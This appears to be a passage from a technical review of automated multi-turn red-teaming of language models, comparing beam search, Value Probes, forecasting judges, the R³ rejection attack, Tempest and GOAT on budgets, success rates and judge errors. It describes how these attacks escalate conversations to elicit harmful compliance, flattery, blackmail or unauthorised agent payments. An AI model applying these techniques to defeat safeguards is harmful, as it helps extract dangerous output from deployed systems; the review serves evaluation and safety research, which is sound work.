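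The forecasting judge needs only text, so it works with any target. But three forecasts for each of the 96 candidates add 288 calls to a large model per audit.

### How a Value Probe works

Jao and Lampinen's other estimator, the Value Probe of October 2026, uses the target's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. The estimator is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results. The target already computes these activations when it processes messages and generates replies, so scoring a branch takes almost no extra computation.

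A Value Probe has to predict something that has not happened yet, whereas most earlier linear probes detect something about the model's present state, such as whether it is being deceptive. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, give evidence that activations contain information about future behaviour. They studied four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They cut each response after every sentence and generated ten completions from each cut to estimate the probability that the finished answer would show a certain behaviour.

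A linear probe trained on these chances predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model and the behaviour. A probe trained only on final answers, where the behaviour is already visible, was much worse at predicting the outcome from earlier sentences, though the gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning. So detecting a behaviour and predicting it seem to rely on different information in the activations.

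Kortukov and colleagues then used a slightly more complex probe to choose each sentence from several candidates, a form of greedy selection that ranks candidates by predicted outcome. Without this selection, 46.2% of one model's answers favored a smaller, earlier reward. Using the probe to select for or against that preference raised the share to 88.9% or lowered it to 5.1%. This experiment steered single responses, whereas *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar probe between turns to predict whether a model will change its answer the next time it reconsiders.

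**Training targets.** To train a Value Probe, Jao and Lampinen start with finished audits in which a judge has scored every node. They work back from the ends of each tree and give every node $s$ a target value based on its children $C(s)$, the nodes one turn later:

$$V_{\text{exp}}(s) = r(s) + \gamma\, \frac{1}{|C(s)|} \sum_{s' \in C(s)} V_{\text{exp}}(s')$$

$$V_{\text{max}}(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_{s' \in C(s)} V_{\text{max}}(s')$$

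A node with no children gets its own score. The Expected Value Probe learns from $V_{\text{exp}}$, and the Max Value Probe learns from $V_{\text{max}}$.

The "Max" in Max Value Probe refers to the best next turn, not to maximum severity. The probe still predicts a discounted sum, so its training target for B in the small tree above would be 1.01, which is higher than any single reply can score.

The two probes worked about equally well on the larger targets. Jao and Lampinen suggest this could be because the average and the maximum of only two children don't differ much. If a node has one child, the two are the same.

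The targets also depend on where the original audits stopped. If the training data comes from beam search, a node that the search dropped has no children, so its target reflects only its present severity. The probe then learns to predict no further increase in severity from such nodes, although the search never continued them.

Each token has its own activations, so the probe needs a way to combine them into one set of numbers for the whole exchange. Jao and Lampinen average the activations from one layer of the target over all the tokens in the latest user turn and reply. The average can reflect earlier turns too, because the target has processed the whole conversation up to that point.

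Every token has equal weight in this average. If the user turn has 300 tokens and the reply has 100, three-quarters of the weight falls on the attacker's words. The forecasting judge is told not to give credit for the attacker's effort alone, but a probe has no such rule. If forceful user turns tend to come before severe replies in the training data, the probe can use that pattern to predict severity. This is fine as long as the pattern also holds during the search.

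**Fitting.** The probe's prediction is $\hat V_t = w^\top h_t$, where the vector $h_t$ is the average. Jao and Lampinen choose the weights $w$ that minimise the squared difference between predictions and target values, and leave the target model unchanged. They fit a separate probe for each behaviour and each target model. They train a probe on every layer and keep the one that does best on validation data. They tried no other pooling method or discount.

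A well-behaved target produces few high scores, so its own audits provide few useful examples for fitting the probe. Jao and Lampinen instead use transcripts and severity scores from audits of a smaller, weaker model, Gemma 3 4B. The larger target reads both sides of each conversation without generating any text, and they fit the probe to its activations.

The probe therefore learns how the larger model's activations look during conversations that went badly for the smaller one, and it can be ready before anyone has audited the larger model. The method assumes that the conversations that go badly for the small model are a useful guide to what will go badly for the large one. In tests on Gemma 3 12B and 27B, these probes led to peak scores within about 0.01 of those from probes trained on the target's own conversations. The tests did not cover transfer between different model families, and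 any version of the method requires access to the target's activations, which companies rarely give to outside testers.

### What a probe might learn instead

A probe can fit its training data well without learning anything that helps rank branches. The usual measure of such a predictor is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

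*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a misleadingly high AUC. A coding agent attempts two tasks ten times each and fails one task once and the other nine times. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate, without looking at the run, gets an AUC of 0.9 across all 20 runs. Within either task its AUC is 0.5, because every run gets the same score.

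The same pattern appeared in real data from about 80,000 runs by coding agents. A predictor that used only the failure rates scored 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks. Predictors that also used the early part of a run mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within tasks.

All the branches in one red-teaming search share a scenario, so a probe that only detects easy scenarios can't help choose between them. Jao and Lampinen report a C-index above 0.8, which is equivalent to AUC for yes-or-no labels. But that figure measures how well the probes detect nodes where the judge already finds the behaviour, not how well they predict which of two sibling nodes will lead to it. Their search results are better evidence of prediction, because beam search reached higher peaks with the probes than with random selection, and a probe that only detected easy scenarios couldn't produce that gain.

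The turn number is another shortcut. With twelve turns and a discount of 0.9, the highest possible value falls from about 7.2 at the first turn to 1 at the last, so a probe can reduce its error just by tracking how far the conversation has gone. That doesn't help beam search either, since it compares branches of equal length. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes that detect whether a conversation contains enough information to answer the user. Their overall AUC was about 0.93. But among conversations at the same turn, a simple classifier given only the user's words did about as well as the probes, and a model based on features such as the total number of turns did better.

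*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe fitted directly to the final reward can take a shortcut by relying on fixed features of the question. The paper instead trains the probe so that its prediction at each step agrees with its prediction at the next, which forces it to follow changes within a response.

In earlier work on probes for present behaviour, Jao and Lampinen found that their probes learned shortcuts. They trained the probes on pairs of conversations, one with the behaviour and one without, and tried four ways of making the one without. When another model wrote the contrasting reply, the probe reached an AUC of 0.94 on new pairs made the same way but averaged only 0.51 on the other kinds, apparently because it had learned the other model's writing style. Probes trained on resampled continuations reached only 0.64 on their own kind but still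 averaged 0.61 on the others. Training on a balanced mixture of all four kinds worked best, with an average of 0.72.

Value Probes lists several checks, such as testing on unseen scenarios and refitting with shuffled labels, but doesn't report the results. The most direct check would be to measure how often the sibling with the higher prediction goes on to reach the higher peak.

### R³: rejecting turns that don't raise the score

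Another October 2026 paper tests how much present severity says about later success. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, describe an attack called R³ that follows a single branch and keeps a new turn only if it beats the best score so far. A second model maintains a short summary for the attacker, which reads the summary instead of the transcript. Each step runs as follows:

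1. The attacker writes a user turn, and the target replies.
2. The judge reads the reply and the task, but not the rest of the conversation. It returns a risk score from 0 to 100, a yes-or-no verdict on whether the attack succeeded, and a short explanation.
3. If the attack succeeded, the run ends.
4. If the score is no higher than the best accepted score, R³ removes the exchange from the conversation that the target sees. Otherwise, it keeps the exchange, and the new score becomes the one to beat.
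5. The summary model records what happened, including why a rejected turn failed.

A run can have up to ten accepted turns and ten rejections, so it uses at most 20 target queries. After ten rejections, R³ accepts every turn whatever its score.

This is rollback with a fixed rule instead of the auditor's judgement. The target's context omits its earlier refusal, but the attacker still has information about what caused it.

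Novikova and colleagues tested R³ on six models from 2024, using 90 tasks from HarmBench and 15 from a smaller set, Crescendo Tasks. They compared it with three published attacks, Crescendo, GOAT and ActorAttack, with every method limited to 20 queries per run. The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one of five runs succeeded. The R³ figures are for the larger of its two attackers, and the comparison figures are the best result among the other methods with either attacker.

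| Target | HarmBench: best other method | HarmBench: R³ | Crescendo Tasks: best other method | Crescendo Tasks: R³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6% | 42.2% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% | 41.1% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.3% | 27.8% | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.2% | 21.1% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 13.3% | 26.7% | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 60.0% |

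R³ did better than every other method on all six targets. Its reported gain of "up to 53%" is in percentage points and comes from comparisons with ActorAttack, which did badly on those targets. The largest gain over the next-best method is about 33 points. Each task in Crescendo Tasks is worth 6.7 points, so R³'s lead on Claude 3.5 Sonnet there is a single task.

On HarmBench, one run of R³ also succeeded more often than five runs of any other method against GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. The paper gives the number of such targets as four in its discussion, but its results table supports only these three. R³'s advantage can't come from extra attempts, since the other methods had up to five times as many queries.

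Novikova and colleagues removed parts of R³ to find out what caused the gains, and averaged the results over two combinations of target and task set.

| Version | Success in five runs |
|---|---|
| Full R³ | 51.1% |
| Rejection, with the judge's explanation in place of the summary | 48.3% |
| Rejection, with no memory of rejected turns | 36.1% |
| No rejection | 35.6% |

Rejecting turns had almost no effect unless the attacker learned from them, so the improvement seems to come mostly from better user turns rather than better choices about which replies to keep. This fits MT-JailBench's earlier finding that the module that writes the turns matters more than the one that controls the search.

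### What the risk score predicts

The acceptance rule assumes that a higher score means the attack is closer to success. Novikova and colleagues tested this by comparing the score at each turn in their logs with whether the attack later succeeded. On HarmBench, the AUC was between 0.59 and 0.70, depending on the target. An AUC of 0.6 means that a turn that came before a success has a higher score than a turn that didn't 60% of the time. On Crescendo Tasks, the AUC was about 0.5, which is no better than guessing, though 15 tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

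The score shows whether the target has begun to engage, but not how close it is to full compliance. On HarmBench, conversations that scored above 20 were two to five times as likely to succeed later as those that scored below 20, but higher scores added little information. For most combinations of target and task set, conversations that scored above 80 without succeeding were less likely than average to succeed later.

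The acceptance rule makes this worse. If a reply scores 90 without completing the task, R³ rejects every later reply that scores 90 or less until it runs out of rejections. Of the runs whose best score reached 80 to 100 without success, only 8.7% went on to succeed, compared with 18.8% of those whose best score was between 40 and 60. In both groups, the remaining queries rarely raised the best score.

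The rule may not be the only cause. Most attacks that score 90 and do what the task requires have already ended in success, so the analysis leaves them out. The remaining attacks with that score may have drifted into harmful content that doesn't meet the task's requirements. The judge's two outputs can also disagree, and in one case a reply was marked as a success with a risk score of only 35.

The AUC figures also describe only the conversations that the acceptance rule allowed to continue. They seem to combine different tasks, which can make a predictor look better than it is at choosing between branches of one conversation.

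Novikova and colleagues suggest either rejecting a turn only if its score falls back to the lowest range or resetting the score to beat once it nears the top, but they did not test either option.

### Do the two results conflict?

R³'s risk score predicted later success poorly, while Jao and Lampinen found that ranking by predicted severity improved a search. These findings are compatible because the R³ judge scored only current risk. A harmless reply that makes a serious failure more likely later should get a low risk score but a high predicted severity. Kortukov and colleagues found the same difference inside models, where the probes that recognised a behaviour predicted it poorly.

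The two papers also used different baselines. Jao and Lampinen compared their predictions with random selection, which even a weak score can beat. When only one of two sibling branches leads to success, a score with an AUC of 0.65 for that choice picks the right one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random selection, and a small advantage can build up over twelve turns. Jao and Lampinen never ranked branches by present severity, so their results don't show that forecasting works better than doing so. Some of their gain may come from present severity, since value includes the latest score and the forecasting judge gives the highest score to behaviour that has already appeared.

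Novikova and colleagues counted completed harmful tasks, while Jao and Lampinen recorded the highest graded score for behaviours such as flattery and blackmail. A search can raise that score without producing any reply that would count as a success under the R³ definition.

The comparison of ranking rules proposed earlier could settle this if it included both the latest severity score and the forecasts. If the latest score does as well, there is little reason to forecast. The R³ results suggest that, until someone runs that test, it is better to use current severity only to set aside clear refusals and to choose among the remaining branches in some other way.

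## What search breadth costs and what it gains

If scores are only a rough guide to which branch to keep, a tester can rely on them less by keeping more branches. But every extra branch takes calls that the tester could use for something else, such as separate conversations. A wide search is worth running only if it finds worse behaviour than other uses of the same number of calls.

### Calls and rereading

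A beam search makes up to b × k × T target calls, or fewer if it stops at its first success. The attacker and the judge add calls of their own. With the settings that Jao and Lampinen used (a width of 4, two candidates and twelve turns), one audit needs the following:

| Purpose | Formula | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Target replies | bkT | 96 |
| Attacker writes user turns, one per call | bkT | 96 |
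| Ranking at random or with a Value Probe | none | 0 |
| Ranking with a forecasting judge, three scores per candidate | 3bkT | 288 |
| Judge scores every reply for the final result | bkT | 96 |

An audit therefore takes 288 calls with random or probe ranking and 576 with the forecasting judge. Having the attacker write both candidates in one call saves 48 calls.

Later calls also cost more than early ones, because a chat model rereads the whole conversation before each reply. Suppose every exchange has the same length. At turn t, the target processes t exchanges, including the new one, so a conversation of T turns takes

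$$1 + 2 + \dots + T = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

exchange-lengths of processing. For twelve turns that is 78. The beam search makes eight calls at each turn, so its 96 calls process 8 × 78 = 624 exchange-lengths. Doubling the width doubles this figure, while doubling the turn limit to 24 nearly quadruples it, because 78 becomes 300.

Caching earlier processing avoids most of the rereading. If the software processed each new exchange only once, the target's total would fall from 624 exchange-lengths to 96. The same applies to the attacker and the judge, which also read the transcript. Without caching, the forecasting judge reads 1,872 exchange-lengths per audit, three times as much as the target.

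The number of target calls is therefore an incomplete measure of compute. Nineteen separate five-turn conversations take 95 calls, almost the same number as the beam search, but process only 285 exchange-lengths of text.

### Three ways to spend 96 calls

With a limit of twelve turns, a tester can use 96 target calls for a beam search with a width of 4 and two candidates per conversation, for greedy selection with eight candidates, or for eight separate conversations. All three make eight calls per turn and process the same amount of text, but they differ in how much they rely on the ranking score.

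The table shows what happens after the first turn under two assumptions. In one, the scores are uninformative and each first turn has a 50% chance of being a dead end. In the other, the scores measure exactly how promising a branch is, and the candidates' scores follow a bell curve. The last row shows how many standard deviations the surviving branches score above the average candidate, on average.

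| | Beam search | Greedy selection | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turns kept | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Worthless scores: chance that only dead ends survive | 6% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Accurate scores: average lead of the survivors | 0.73 | 1.42 | 0 |

Greedy selection does best when scores are accurate and worst when they are worthless. Running separate conversations is safest when scores are worthless but gains nothing from accurate ones. Beam search gives up about half of greedy selection's lead but is much less likely to lose everything. R³'s risk scores predicted later success only weakly, so real scores probably fall between the two extremes, where a compromise like beam search makes sense.

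Greedy selection also needs eight different continuations of the same conversation. DialTree's attacker had begun to repeat itself at eight candidates per branch, so the actual advantage of choosing among eight is probably smaller than the table suggests.

### Tempest against repeated attempts

Zhou and Arel compared Tempest with Crescendo and GOAT, two attacks that follow one conversation at a time. They tested the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench on three target models that were already old when the paper appeared in 2025. Every method had a five-turn limit and used Mixtral-8x22B as the attacker model. The table gives success rates and the query counts reported in the paper.

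| Method | Queries | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo, one attempt | 6 | 40.0% | 31.7% | 28.0% |
| Crescendo, ten attempts | 60 | 80.4% | 70.9% | 77.0% |
| GOAT, one attempt | 6 | 55.7% | 46.6% | 55.0% |
| GOAT, ten attempts | 60 | 91.6% | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| Tempest, one search | 44.0 to 51.8 | 100% | 97% | 92% |

One Tempest search uses about eight times as many queries as one GOAT conversation, so comparing them one to one is misleading. Ten GOAT attempts make a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, Tempest is 9 points ahead on GPT-4 and 1 point ahead on Llama, though with 100 requests the Llama lead could easily be chance.

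The GOAT results also show that some tasks are harder than others. If every attempt on every task had the same 46.6% chance of success on GPT-4, ten attempts would succeed at least once on $1 - 0.534^{10}$, or 99.8%, of tasks. The reported figure is 87.9%. A simple explanation is that GOAT succeeds 53% of the time on 88% of the tasks and never on the other 12%, in which case another ten attempts would find nothing new. The numbers could also fit if difficulty varies more gradually, and then further attempts would still help a little.

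If both methods faced the same tasks, Tempest succeeded on at least 9 of the 12 tasks that GOAT failed to solve in ten attempts. This is better evidence for Tempest than its higher average, because GOAT had repeated chances at these tasks. It doesn't show that the tree search was responsible, since the two methods also give the attacker different instructions.

### Where the query counts mislead

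Zhou and Arel write that Tempest needs fewer queries than the repeated baselines. But Tempest's figures are averages per successful attack, while the baselines' 60 queries are the total for ten complete attempts. A tester who wants only one failure per task would stop repeating GOAT once it succeeded.

The published rates are enough to estimate how many queries that would take on GPT-4. About 47% of tasks would end after the first attempt, at 6 queries. Another 41% would end between the second and tenth attempts, at 12 to 60 queries. The successful tasks would average between 9 and 31 queries, compared with 48.2 for Tempest. Tempest finds more failures on GPT-4 but probably uses more queries for each one.

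Other papers count effort in equally incompatible ways. When *TRACE* tests its defence against several attacks, it runs all three attempts of X-Teaming and Crescendo even if the first succeeds, and counts each failed attempt as using the full limit of seven or ten turns. ActorAttack stops at its first success. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, stopping early reduces the average from three attempts to 1.75, so the same attack appears to take about 40% less effort.

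*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* reports a query count that includes failed searches. It ran 1,000 tests (100 requests on each of ten newer models) with up to six branches and five turns. The tests used more than 97,000 queries, or about 97 each. This is roughly twice the original Tempest figure, although the total may include calls to the attacker and the judge.

The attack's success rate ranged from 42% to 100% across the ten models and was at least 96% on six of them. Against Kimi K2, it fell from 97% to 42% when the model reasoned before answering. The attack still worked on many later models, but these results don't show what breadth contributed, because every model faced the same search.

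### One branch or five

Zhou and Arel did vary breadth on GPT-4. Tempest succeeded on 41% of tasks with one branch and 97% with five.

With one branch, Tempest did slightly worse than a single GOAT conversation, so its lead with five branches must come from what it does with the extra branches. But adding branches increases the number of queries and also lets Tempest select among branches and share information between them, so the comparison doesn't separate these effects. Zhou and Arel describe the number they varied both as the branching factor and as the number of active branches, so it could be the candidates per branch, the beam width or both.

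Extra attempts alone could explain much of the rise. Five independent attempts, each with a 41% chance of success on every task, would give a 92.9% success rate. Repeated attempts usually do worse than this formula predicts, as GOAT's did, so five restarts would probably achieve less than 97%. A proper control would restart the single-branch version until it had used as many queries as the five-branch search.

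Zhang and colleagues measured how budget affects five published attacks. They first ran each attack much as its developers had designed it, allowing up to 50 interactions with the target per task. They then limited every attack to ten interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The table shows success rates on 159 HarmBench tasks for two of their four targets.

| Attack | GPT-4o, up to 50 | GPT-4o, up to 10 | GPT-5, up to 50 | GPT-5, up to 10 |
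|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 31.8% |

Each attack used its own judge, so changes within a row mean more than differences between rows. The three attacks that lost the most were the ones that normally switch approach, restart or back up repeatedly. Chain of Attack and X-Teaming lost more on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o, which suggests extra search matters more when the target is harder to break. Crescendo hardly changed. Its 5-point gain on GPT-4o with a smaller budget is probably random variation, and changes of that size in the other rows may be too.

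Zhang and colleagues also combined Crescendo's way of writing user turns with X-Teaming's rules for revising, retrying and restarting. With the budget controlled, the combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 targets, and on several it scored more than 20 points above Crescendo. Better control of the search therefore still helps when the attacker already writes good turns, although the earlier comparison of modules found that the writing matters more.

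### The Value Probes experiment

Jao and Lampinen's experiment separates breadth from ranking more cleanly. They audited three versions of Google's open model Gemma 3, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, for 18 behaviours. The behaviours came from the default list of Bloom, another automated testing tool, and included flattery, blackmail and disregard for animal welfare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the user turns in every condition.

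The experiment compared five methods:

- Petri, in which the auditor follows one conversation and decides when to roll back.
- Beam search that chooses its four survivors at random from the eight candidates.
- Beam search ranked by the Expected Value Probe, which learned from the average of later scores.
- Beam search ranked by the Max Value Probe, which learned from the best continuation.
- Beam search ranked by Claude Opus 4.8's forecast of the target's behaviour.

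Each method ran ten audits for every behaviour and model size, or 540 in total. Afterwards, a judge scored every reply from 0 to 1, and each audit's highest score became its result.

Petri calls the target once per turn and the beam search calls it eight times, so Jao and Lampinen matched them by tokens. They read each Petri audit only up to the point where it had used as many tokens as a beam search of the same scenario. They calculated this cut-off separately for the auditor's tokens and the target's tokens and used the later one, which favours Petri.

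The table gives the average peak score over the 18 behaviours, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, token-matched | 0.51 ± 0.11 | 0.57 ± 0.10 | 0.57 ± 0.10 |
| Beam search, random selection | 0.74 ± 0.08 | 0.72 ± 0.09 | 0.72 ± 0.10 |
| Beam search, Expected Value Probe | 0.81 ± 0.09 | 0.79 ± 0.08 | 0.81 ± 0.08 |
| Beam search, Max Value Probe | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.80 ± 0.07 |
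| Beam search, Opus 4.8 forecasts | 0.85 ± 0.08 | 0.81 ± 0.09 | 0.76 ± 0.08 |

Many of these intervals overlap because some behaviours are easy to elicit with any method and others are hard. Comparing two methods on the same behaviour removes that variation. Jao and Lampinen therefore calculated the difference between methods for each of the 18 behaviours and averaged the results.

**Structure.** Random selection beat Petri by 0.24 ± 0.11 on the smallest model, 0.15 ± 0.10 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.15 ± 0.11 on the largest. It did better on 14 or 15 of the 18 behaviours at each size. Random selection ignores all scores while the search runs, so ranking can't explain the gain.

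Ranking with either probe improved on random selection by 0.06 to 0.10, and all six intervals exclude zero. The forecasting judge clearly helped on the two smaller models, but its gain on the largest was 0.04 ± 0.07, which is compatible with no gain.

Roughly two-thirds of the probes' lead over Petri comes from the change in search structure and one-third from better ranking. The split is similar at all three sizes.

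The forecasting judge's results did not justify its extra calls in this experiment. It never had a clear lead over the Max Value Probe, and the two probes were within 0.05 of it on average at every size. But it made 288 extra calls per audit, or about 155,000 over the 540 audits. The token matching covers only the auditor and the target, so this method also used much more compute than Petri in total. A probe needs almost no compute to make predictions during the search, but training it first requires scored audits.

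Testers can reduce that overhead by training probes on audits of the smallest model and reusing them on larger ones. In Jao and Lampinen's tests on the larger Gemma 3 models, these probes matched ones trained on the target's own audits. On Gemma 4 31B, a model from the next generation, both kinds of probe averaged 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random selection, and each beat random selection on 15 of the 18 behaviours. A different judge scored the Gemma 4 audits, so these figures aren't comparable with the table.

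### What the structure gain includes

The gain from random selection is the largest effect in the experiment, but its cause is hard to identify because beam search differs from Petri in several ways at once. Beam search follows several conversations, prevents the auditor from giving up on one early, and requires the auditor only to write user turns.

Beam search may also produce more replies for the same number of tokens. If the token count includes rereading, a beam search of 96 calls processes as much text as one unbroken conversation of about 35 turns. The judge would choose the beam search's peak from 96 replies and Petri's from about 35. More replies give the target more chances to fail and the judge more chances to make a mistake. Rollback shortens Petri's transcripts, which narrows the gap. The advantage comes from running short conversations in parallel, so eight separate conversations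 would have it too, without any beam.

Random selection gradually loses variety, whereas eight separate conversations keep all eight first turns until the end. At each turn the search draws four survivors from four pairs of siblings. Any two survivors have a 1 in 7 chance of being siblings, since only one of the other seven candidates has the same parent. After ten rounds of selection following the first turn, two live branches trace back to different first turns with probability $(6/7)^{10}$, or about 21%.

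This loss could make random selection worse than separate conversations. But branching also tries two continuations of every surviving conversation, which might help if a target's reply at a single turn often decides the outcome. Jao and Lampinen's experiment can't show which effect is larger, because it has no condition with separate conversations.

It also has no greedy condition with eight candidates, so the benefit of keeping four branches is unclear. Trying eight continuations of a single good branch might do as well. Every beam search used a width of 4 and two candidates, so the results don't show whether a width of 8 would find more or a width of 2 would be enough.

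Running two more conditions of 540 audits each, one greedy and one with separate conversations, would answer the main question. Each would need 51,840 target calls, the same as the existing beam searches. If the separate conversations also reached about 0.72 on the larger models, the tester could get most of the gain without ranking or access to the transcript. If they fell well below that, branching mid-conversation would account for the gain.

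### The resampling argument

Xiaoxue Yang and others argued in 2025 that the apparent advantage of multi-turn attacks may come largely from repeated sampling, an objection that Novikova and colleagues discuss. A five-turn conversation sends the target five messages, so it may succeed more often than one prompt simply because it gets more tries.

If this is right, the conversation adds little, and the tester could send separate prompts instead, which would also take less computation. When each call reprocesses the earlier turns, 96 calls within twelve-turn conversations process the equivalent of 624 exchanges, compared with 96 for separate prompts. The same amount of computation therefore allows 6.5 times as many single-turn attempts.

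Novikova and colleagues give three replies. The first is that all the attacks they compared had the same query budget, and one run of R³ beat five runs of the others on several targets. This is good evidence that R³'s lead over those attacks doesn't come from extra tries. But the other attacks were also multi-turn, so the result doesn't show that conversations beat repeated single prompts.

The second reply is a partial concession. About half of R³'s queries are retries of a rejected turn, which Novikova and colleagues accept as an accurate description of the method. Only 15% to 21% of rejections led directly to an accepted turn, and 68% to 94% of multi-turn runs, depending on the target, used up all their retries.

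The last reply from Novikova and colleagues is the most persuasive. Two versions of R³ had quite different success rates depending on what the attacker remembered about the rejected turns. They put the difference at 20 points, though their published averages show 15. Blind resampling can't explain the gap, because both versions had the same number of retries.

However, a single-turn attacker can also learn from failure. Tree of Attacks, for example, rewrites a prompt in response to feedback and sends each version to the target in a fresh context. The memory result therefore shows that informed retries beat uninformed ones, whether or not the retries belong to one conversation. Novikova and colleagues leave a direct comparison with repeated single prompts, at a matched budget, to future work.

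*M2S* (2025) provides some support for the resampling argument. It converts successful multi-turn attacks into single prompts and finds that the prompts often work as well as the original conversations or better, so a target can sometimes fail without a real back-and-forth. But the prompts came from existing conversations, and an attacker might have struggled to find them without holding those conversations first.

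*David vs. Goliath* (2026) avoids that problem by training both single-turn and multi-turn attackers from the start. The attackers try to get a tool-using agent to break its rules. On the hardest tasks, the single-turn attacker reached a peak success rate of 73.1% during training, and the attacker with up to three turns reached 77.4%. The single-turn attacker had a larger token budget, but both ended up writing messages of about 70 tokens. A 4-point difference between two training runs is weak evidence that extra turns helped.

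*APort Vault* (2026), which tests whether attackers can get AI agents to make unauthorised payments, shows how one technique can produce most of the difference between single-turn and multi-turn success rates. Summed across categories at difficulty levels 2 to 4, 10 of 38,204 single-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 130 of 36,436 multi-turn attempts, a rate about fourteen times as high. But 112 of the 130 came from one category, in which a cluster of sessions relied on forged receipts. Without that category, there were 9 single-turn and 18 multi-turn successes, from similar numbers of attempts. The multi-turn rate is still about twice as high, but the counts are too small to support a firm conclusion.

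*MultiBreak* found a clearer advantage for conversations when each method had one attempt per request. But one attempt at a six-turn conversation makes six target calls, so the comparison is open to the objection that Yang and others raised.

Repeated sampling also works well across conversations. Zhang and colleagues compared a pool of distinct strategies, written in advance, with repeated runs of one fixed strategy in which the attacker's wording was made more random. Both conditions used the same rules for revising turns and controlling the search. The fixed strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while the pool improved more slowly, and both ended at about the same level. A tester may get enough variety from the attacker's randomness without planning different approaches.

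There is still good reason to doubt that resampling explains everything, because the early turns of a gradually escalating attack don't ask for anything harmful. If only the last of five turns contains a harmful request, the conversation makes one attempt, and the first four turns matter only if they change how the target answers it. Counting all five turns as attempts overstates the role of chance, although it seems fair for attacks that make some version of the harmful request at every turn.

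A direct test would give both attackers the same model, the same memory of failed attempts and the same number of target calls, then repeat the comparison with the same number of tokens for each. It should report results by technique, as *APort Vault* does, because an average could hide one technique that depends on conversation among many that don't. Some failures, such as abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, would still need at least two turns. Separate single prompts can't reproduce that exchange unless the tester writes the earlier turns into the prompt.

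## Judge errors and the definition of success

All the results in the previous section rely on a judge, and a wider search gives the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent. An audit with 96 harmless replies, the number in Jao and Lampinen's beam searches, then has a $1 - 0.99^{96}$, or 62%, chance of at least one false alarm, so a target that never misbehaves would appear to fail in most audits of that size.

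### How search selects mistakes

False alarms distort the results most when the target is safe. Suppose a target fails in 1 reply out of 1,000, and the judge catches every real failure. An audit of 96 replies has a 9% chance of containing a real failure and a 62% chance of containing a false alarm, so most reported failures are false alarms. About 65% of audits report a failure, compared with 85% for a target that fails ten times as often, so the two targets look fairly similar.

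Graded scores have the same problem. Suppose all 96 replies are equally severe, and the judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest of the 96 scores will overstate the true severity by about 0.25 on average. For a token-matched Petri audit, estimated earlier at 35 replies, the overstatement is about 0.21. Random errors of this size would therefore explain only about 0.04 of beam search's lead over Petri, which was 0.15 to 0.24 with random selection.

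Reporting the maximum score is enough to select an overrated reply, even if the judge plays no part in the search. If the same judge ranks the branches, its errors also affect what the search explores next.

Random errors do limited damage to the ranking, since a lucky score at turn 3 gives a branch no special advantage at turn 4. Systematic errors do more damage. If a judge overrates every reply that discusses a sensitive topic at length, a branch that reaches such a topic will keep getting high scores, and its descendants can fill the beam. Because these errors are not independent, false alarms may be concentrated in fewer audits, with perhaps dozens in each. Asking the same judge again will usually produce the same mistake.

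### A small study with two judges

The student project on mental-health conversations mentioned earlier shows how much a comparison can depend on the judge. The student used 20 opening messages from a dataset of mental-health dialogues to test an older open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, in conversations of up to three turns.

During the search, a judge based on hand-written rules scored replies from 0 (safe) to 3 (severely unsafe). The rules checked for patterns such as overly directive advice, encouragement of emotional dependence and failure to suggest other support. A conversation counted as a mild concern if any reply scored at least 1, and as a serious failure if any reply scored at least 2.

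The project compared four attackers, each with a setting of four candidates per turn:

- A greedy attacker took user turns from fixed templates and kept the exchange with the highest score.
- A rule-based attacker chose its turns according to the target's previous reply.
- A beam search kept two branches, ranked by maximum and cumulative severity.
- An adaptive attacker grouped its turns by type and kept a running estimate $Q$ of how well each type scored. After a reply with score $r$, it changed the estimate to $Q + 0.25(r - Q)$, and it used high-scoring types more often.

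A language-model judge later rescored some of the replies. The table shows the share of conversations that the rules flagged and the share of rescored replies that the judge rated a mild concern.

| Attacker | Conversations flagged by the rules | Rescored replies flagged by the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 50% | 12.5% |
| Rule-based | 30% | 0% |
| Beam search | 60% | 5.9% |
| Adaptive | 60% | 18.8% |

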